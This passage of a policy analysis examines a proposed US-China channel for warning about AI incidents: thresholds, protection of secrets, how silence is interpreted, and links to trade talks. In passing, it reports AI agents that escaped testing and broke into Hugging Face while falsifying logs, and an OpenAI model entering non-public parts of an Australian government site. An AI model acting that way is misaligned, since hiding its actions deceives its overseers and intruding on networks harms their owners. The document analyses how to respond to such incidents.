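A direct line between Washington and Beijing is useful only if someone has information to pass on. Suppose an AI agent being tested at an American laboratory escapes and enters the network of a Chinese port. For a warning to help the port, the laboratory has to notice the escape, it has to tell the US government, an American official has to judge the escape serious enough to call Beijing, and a Chinese official has to understand the message and pass it to someone who can act. If each of these four steps works 80 percent of the time, the warning gets through 41 percent of the time. If each works 95 percent of the time, it gets through 81 percent of the time.

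The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide what they were doing by falsifying logs, according to VOA. A laboratory may therefore take some time to discover an escape, and longer to work out how far it went. Even then, no federal law specifically requires the laboratory to tell the US government. In China, several agencies share responsibility for AI, so a report may reach one that has no part in the channel.

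Analysts who spoke to VOA had different thresholds in mind. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government site for Medicare statistics. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the site had been Chinese, the incident would have met Triolo's definition but not Chan's.

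A low threshold produces many warnings, which officials may start to ignore. With a high one, a government may say nothing in the early hours of an incident, when its severity is still unknown and a warning could do the most good. The two governments could instead set two levels, with technical staff exchanging routine notices of unauthorised access and more serious cases going to senior officials. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both countries' leaders quickly.

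Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The Geneva talks show what could happen without them. A diplomat who took the call about the port could write down the message, but might not know to ask which machines the agent had used or whether disconnecting the network would stop it.

**Protection for secrets.** Triolo also thinks that the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information. The port's engineers would most like to know how the agent got in, but telling them could reveal a software flaw that also exists in American networks, and perhaps how good the model is at finding such flaws. A first warning could leave this out and give the time of the break-in, the addresses involved, a way to recognise the agent, and a statement that no government had sent it. The port could then isolate the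 affected machines without learning how to attack other people's machines.

The last part of that warning, that no government sent the agent, may matter most. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack if the two lack shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond. A channel can prevent such a mistake, but it also changes how a government interprets the other side's silence.

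Suppose Chinese officials find an American agent in a network and see a 40 percent chance that the US government sent it. They believe that after a real accident Washington would warn them 80 percent of the time. After a deliberate attack it would send a false warning 20 percent of the time, to disguise what it had done. If a warning comes, they should lower their estimate of an attack to

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.08 / 0.56 = 14 percent

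If no warning comes, they should raise it to 73 percent. The next table compares this with a case in which American companies report so few accidents that Washington can warn of only 40 percent of them:

| How often Washington warns of real accidents | Suspicion of an attack after a warning | Suspicion of an attack after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 14 percent | 73 percent |
| 40 percent | 25 percent | 47 percent |

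Good domestic reporting makes a warning from Washington more reassuring to China, but China will also find silence more alarming because it can no longer assume that Washington didn't know. A government that strengthens its reporting rules and then hesitates to call could come under more suspicion than if it had never built the channel. The two governments could reduce this danger by agreeing that either may ask about an incident it has discovered and expect an answer within a few hours. A promise to answer would matter as much as a promise to warn, since China did not connect the American defence secretary's crisis call in 2023.

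### What each step cost

The next table lists the main drawbacks of each step and the position that best predicts that step. Most of the drawbacks would arise only if the governments later defined the words precisely.

| Step | Cost to the United States | Cost to China | Position that best predicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Officials' time, and perhaps some insight into its experts' thinking | Officials' time | Scepticism: rivals talk but find little to agree on |
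| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | None, unless it planned to let AI decide on a launch | The same | Parallel action: each state does what it wanted to do anyway |
| Agreement to talk, May 2026 | Some embarrassment for an administration that dislikes global AI governance | The risk that talks become a way to restrain its industry | Fear of shared disaster, after Mythos |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Little so far; later, having to admit its companies' failures | The same | Scepticism, which allows for an emergency channel |
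| Proposal to exchange testing practices, November 2026 | Some knowledge of testing methods, if the exchange happens | The same, if it agrees | Parallel action, in which states use talks to compare methods |
| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | None until somebody defines "major"; after that, some speed in battle | The same, if it accepts Bessent's version | Scepticism: a rule that gives neither side a lead |

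These matches are loose. A supporter of early results would also have recommended an incident channel, and might point out that the Geneva talks produced nothing visible and then lapsed. A realist could explain the nuclear statement as easily as Sheehan can. The sceptics' view fits the record well partly because every position expects rivals to take the least demanding steps first.

The steps in the table give each government little reason to trust the other more, because a government that secretly meant to race could have taken all of them while giving up almost nothing. A written threshold for when to call would make their later conduct more informative, because a government that discovered an incident would know whether the other should have called.

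The case for joint technical standards has the least support in the record. Its supporters would expect early agreement on definitions, because definitions take little effort and both sides need them. By mid-November the two governments had agreed in principle on a channel but had no public definition of an incident. They may have needed more time, since less than eight weeks had passed since the summit.

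### The rivalry that continued

While the governments were agreeing to talk, each kept trying to limit the other's access to technology. In a White House memo before the May summit, Kratsios accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, as Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports. Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of an AI agent tool with Chinese founders, according to TAG24.

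The response to Mythos shows how narrow the cooperation was. Anthropic let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. The group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries but included no Chinese institution, and Anthropic's head refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. In June the US government restricted foreign access to the model. So Americans withheld the best available defence against the danger that had brought the two governments back to talks. They had a good reason, because the same model could have helped Chinese hackers find flaws in American networks.

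On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including rented ones. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a rule restricting access took effect on the day Trump met Xi. Chinese companies had been renting computing power in Southeast Asia to train models on Nvidia chips they could not buy, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Beijing called the restrictions "economic coercion", and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

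The Straits Times reports that the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting nevertheless promised greater cooperation on AI. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan says that the United States seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. This fairly describes what Bessent has said in public. On those terms, China would be helping to make the race safer for a rival that intends to win it. China might still accept them if its government worried enough about accidents, as Grieco's formula allows.

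### Whether trade explains the talks

The AI agreements could be by-products of trade diplomacy. Perhaps neither government cared much about AI safety, and the talks gave two presidents who wanted calmer trade relations something more to announce.

Both the negotiators and the timing link the AI talks to trade. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai cites a Reuters report, published after the May summit, that the two countries' trade negotiating teams were now mainly coordinating AI issues. A finance minister leads the American side, and the alert system first came up at trade talks. In September the White House announced the incident channel alongside lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, Chinese purchases of American coal and the loan or transfer of two pandas to an American zoo, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.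 The governments had also extended their trade truce by two months beyond 10 November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

China had reasons to want talks of almost any kind. In May, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing hoped to prolong the truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. After Shenzhen, the Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen said China's goal had been to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". If he is right, Chinese officials could consider an AI dialogue a success even if it produced no threshold.

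But the negotiators' jobs are weaker evidence of the governments' motives than they seem. The Fudan analysis gives a practical reason for using the trade teams: they already met often and had a fairly stable channel. Governments that sincerely feared an AI accident might have made the same choice. Trade also does little to explain the nuclear statement of November 2024, which each side made for its own reasons.

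If China had agreed to the dialogue mainly in exchange for looser chip controls, it would have had a strong reason to suspend the dialogue when the controls became tighter. Instead, it promised more cooperation on AI. That counts against a direct exchange of safety for chips, but not against the broader explanation that China talks about AI to keep the whole relationship calm. The truce was still in force in November, and it expires in January 2027. If the truce collapsed and the AI talks continued, that would be good evidence that both governments valued the talks for their own sake.

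Trade diplomacy therefore accounts well for when the talks happened and who took part, but less well for what they were about. A negotiator who only wanted another item for a fact sheet could have proposed a conference or a scholarship programme, so the choice of an incident channel suggests that somebody expected incidents.

The trade connection also has a practical drawback. The Fudan analysis predicts that the dialogue will lean towards trade-related subjects such as export controls, which MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep out of it. According to TAG24, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University likewise told the news agency AFP that separate meetings on chips might improve the atmosphere. Trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions, so they may hold back a safety measure until the other side offers something in return.

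### How much the incidents of 2026 mattered

Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue in May, before the break-in at Hugging Face in July, so rogue agents cannot have frightened the two governments into talking. Mythos came early enough to be a cause, but it was a warning about what attackers might do with a model, and no accident had yet occurred.

The summer's incidents may have changed the subject of the talks. In May, Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. By September, American negotiators were proposing an alert system. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an agent entering someone else's network without permission, which closely matches what had happened at Hugging Face and in Australia.

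This is suggestive but not conclusive. MacCarthy and Schonander were already discussing Triolo's idea of a "crisis management mechanism" before the Hugging Face break-in became public, and Washington and Beijing could copy the military hotlines they had long used. The incidents probably helped win support for an existing idea. No official on either side is known to have said publicly that the incidents were the reason for the channel.

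They may also have contributed to a change in Trump's language. The Straits Times reported that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November he said AI "may be too super" and announced joint guardrails with Xi. But KJZZ links the announcement to more recent pressure at home, where a growing number of technology outages had led Trump to replace the White House cyber director. At the Shenzhen summit he had still called AI "almost completely good".

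The incidents also put more pressure on the United States than on China. In both prominent cases the agents ran on an American company's models, so the United States had the more obvious need for a way to tell other countries that it had not ordered an attack. Chinese officials could support the channel at little risk while the embarrassing calls seemed likely to come from Washington. If a Chinese company's agent broke into an American network, they would face the harder choice of whether to call before the Americans found out.
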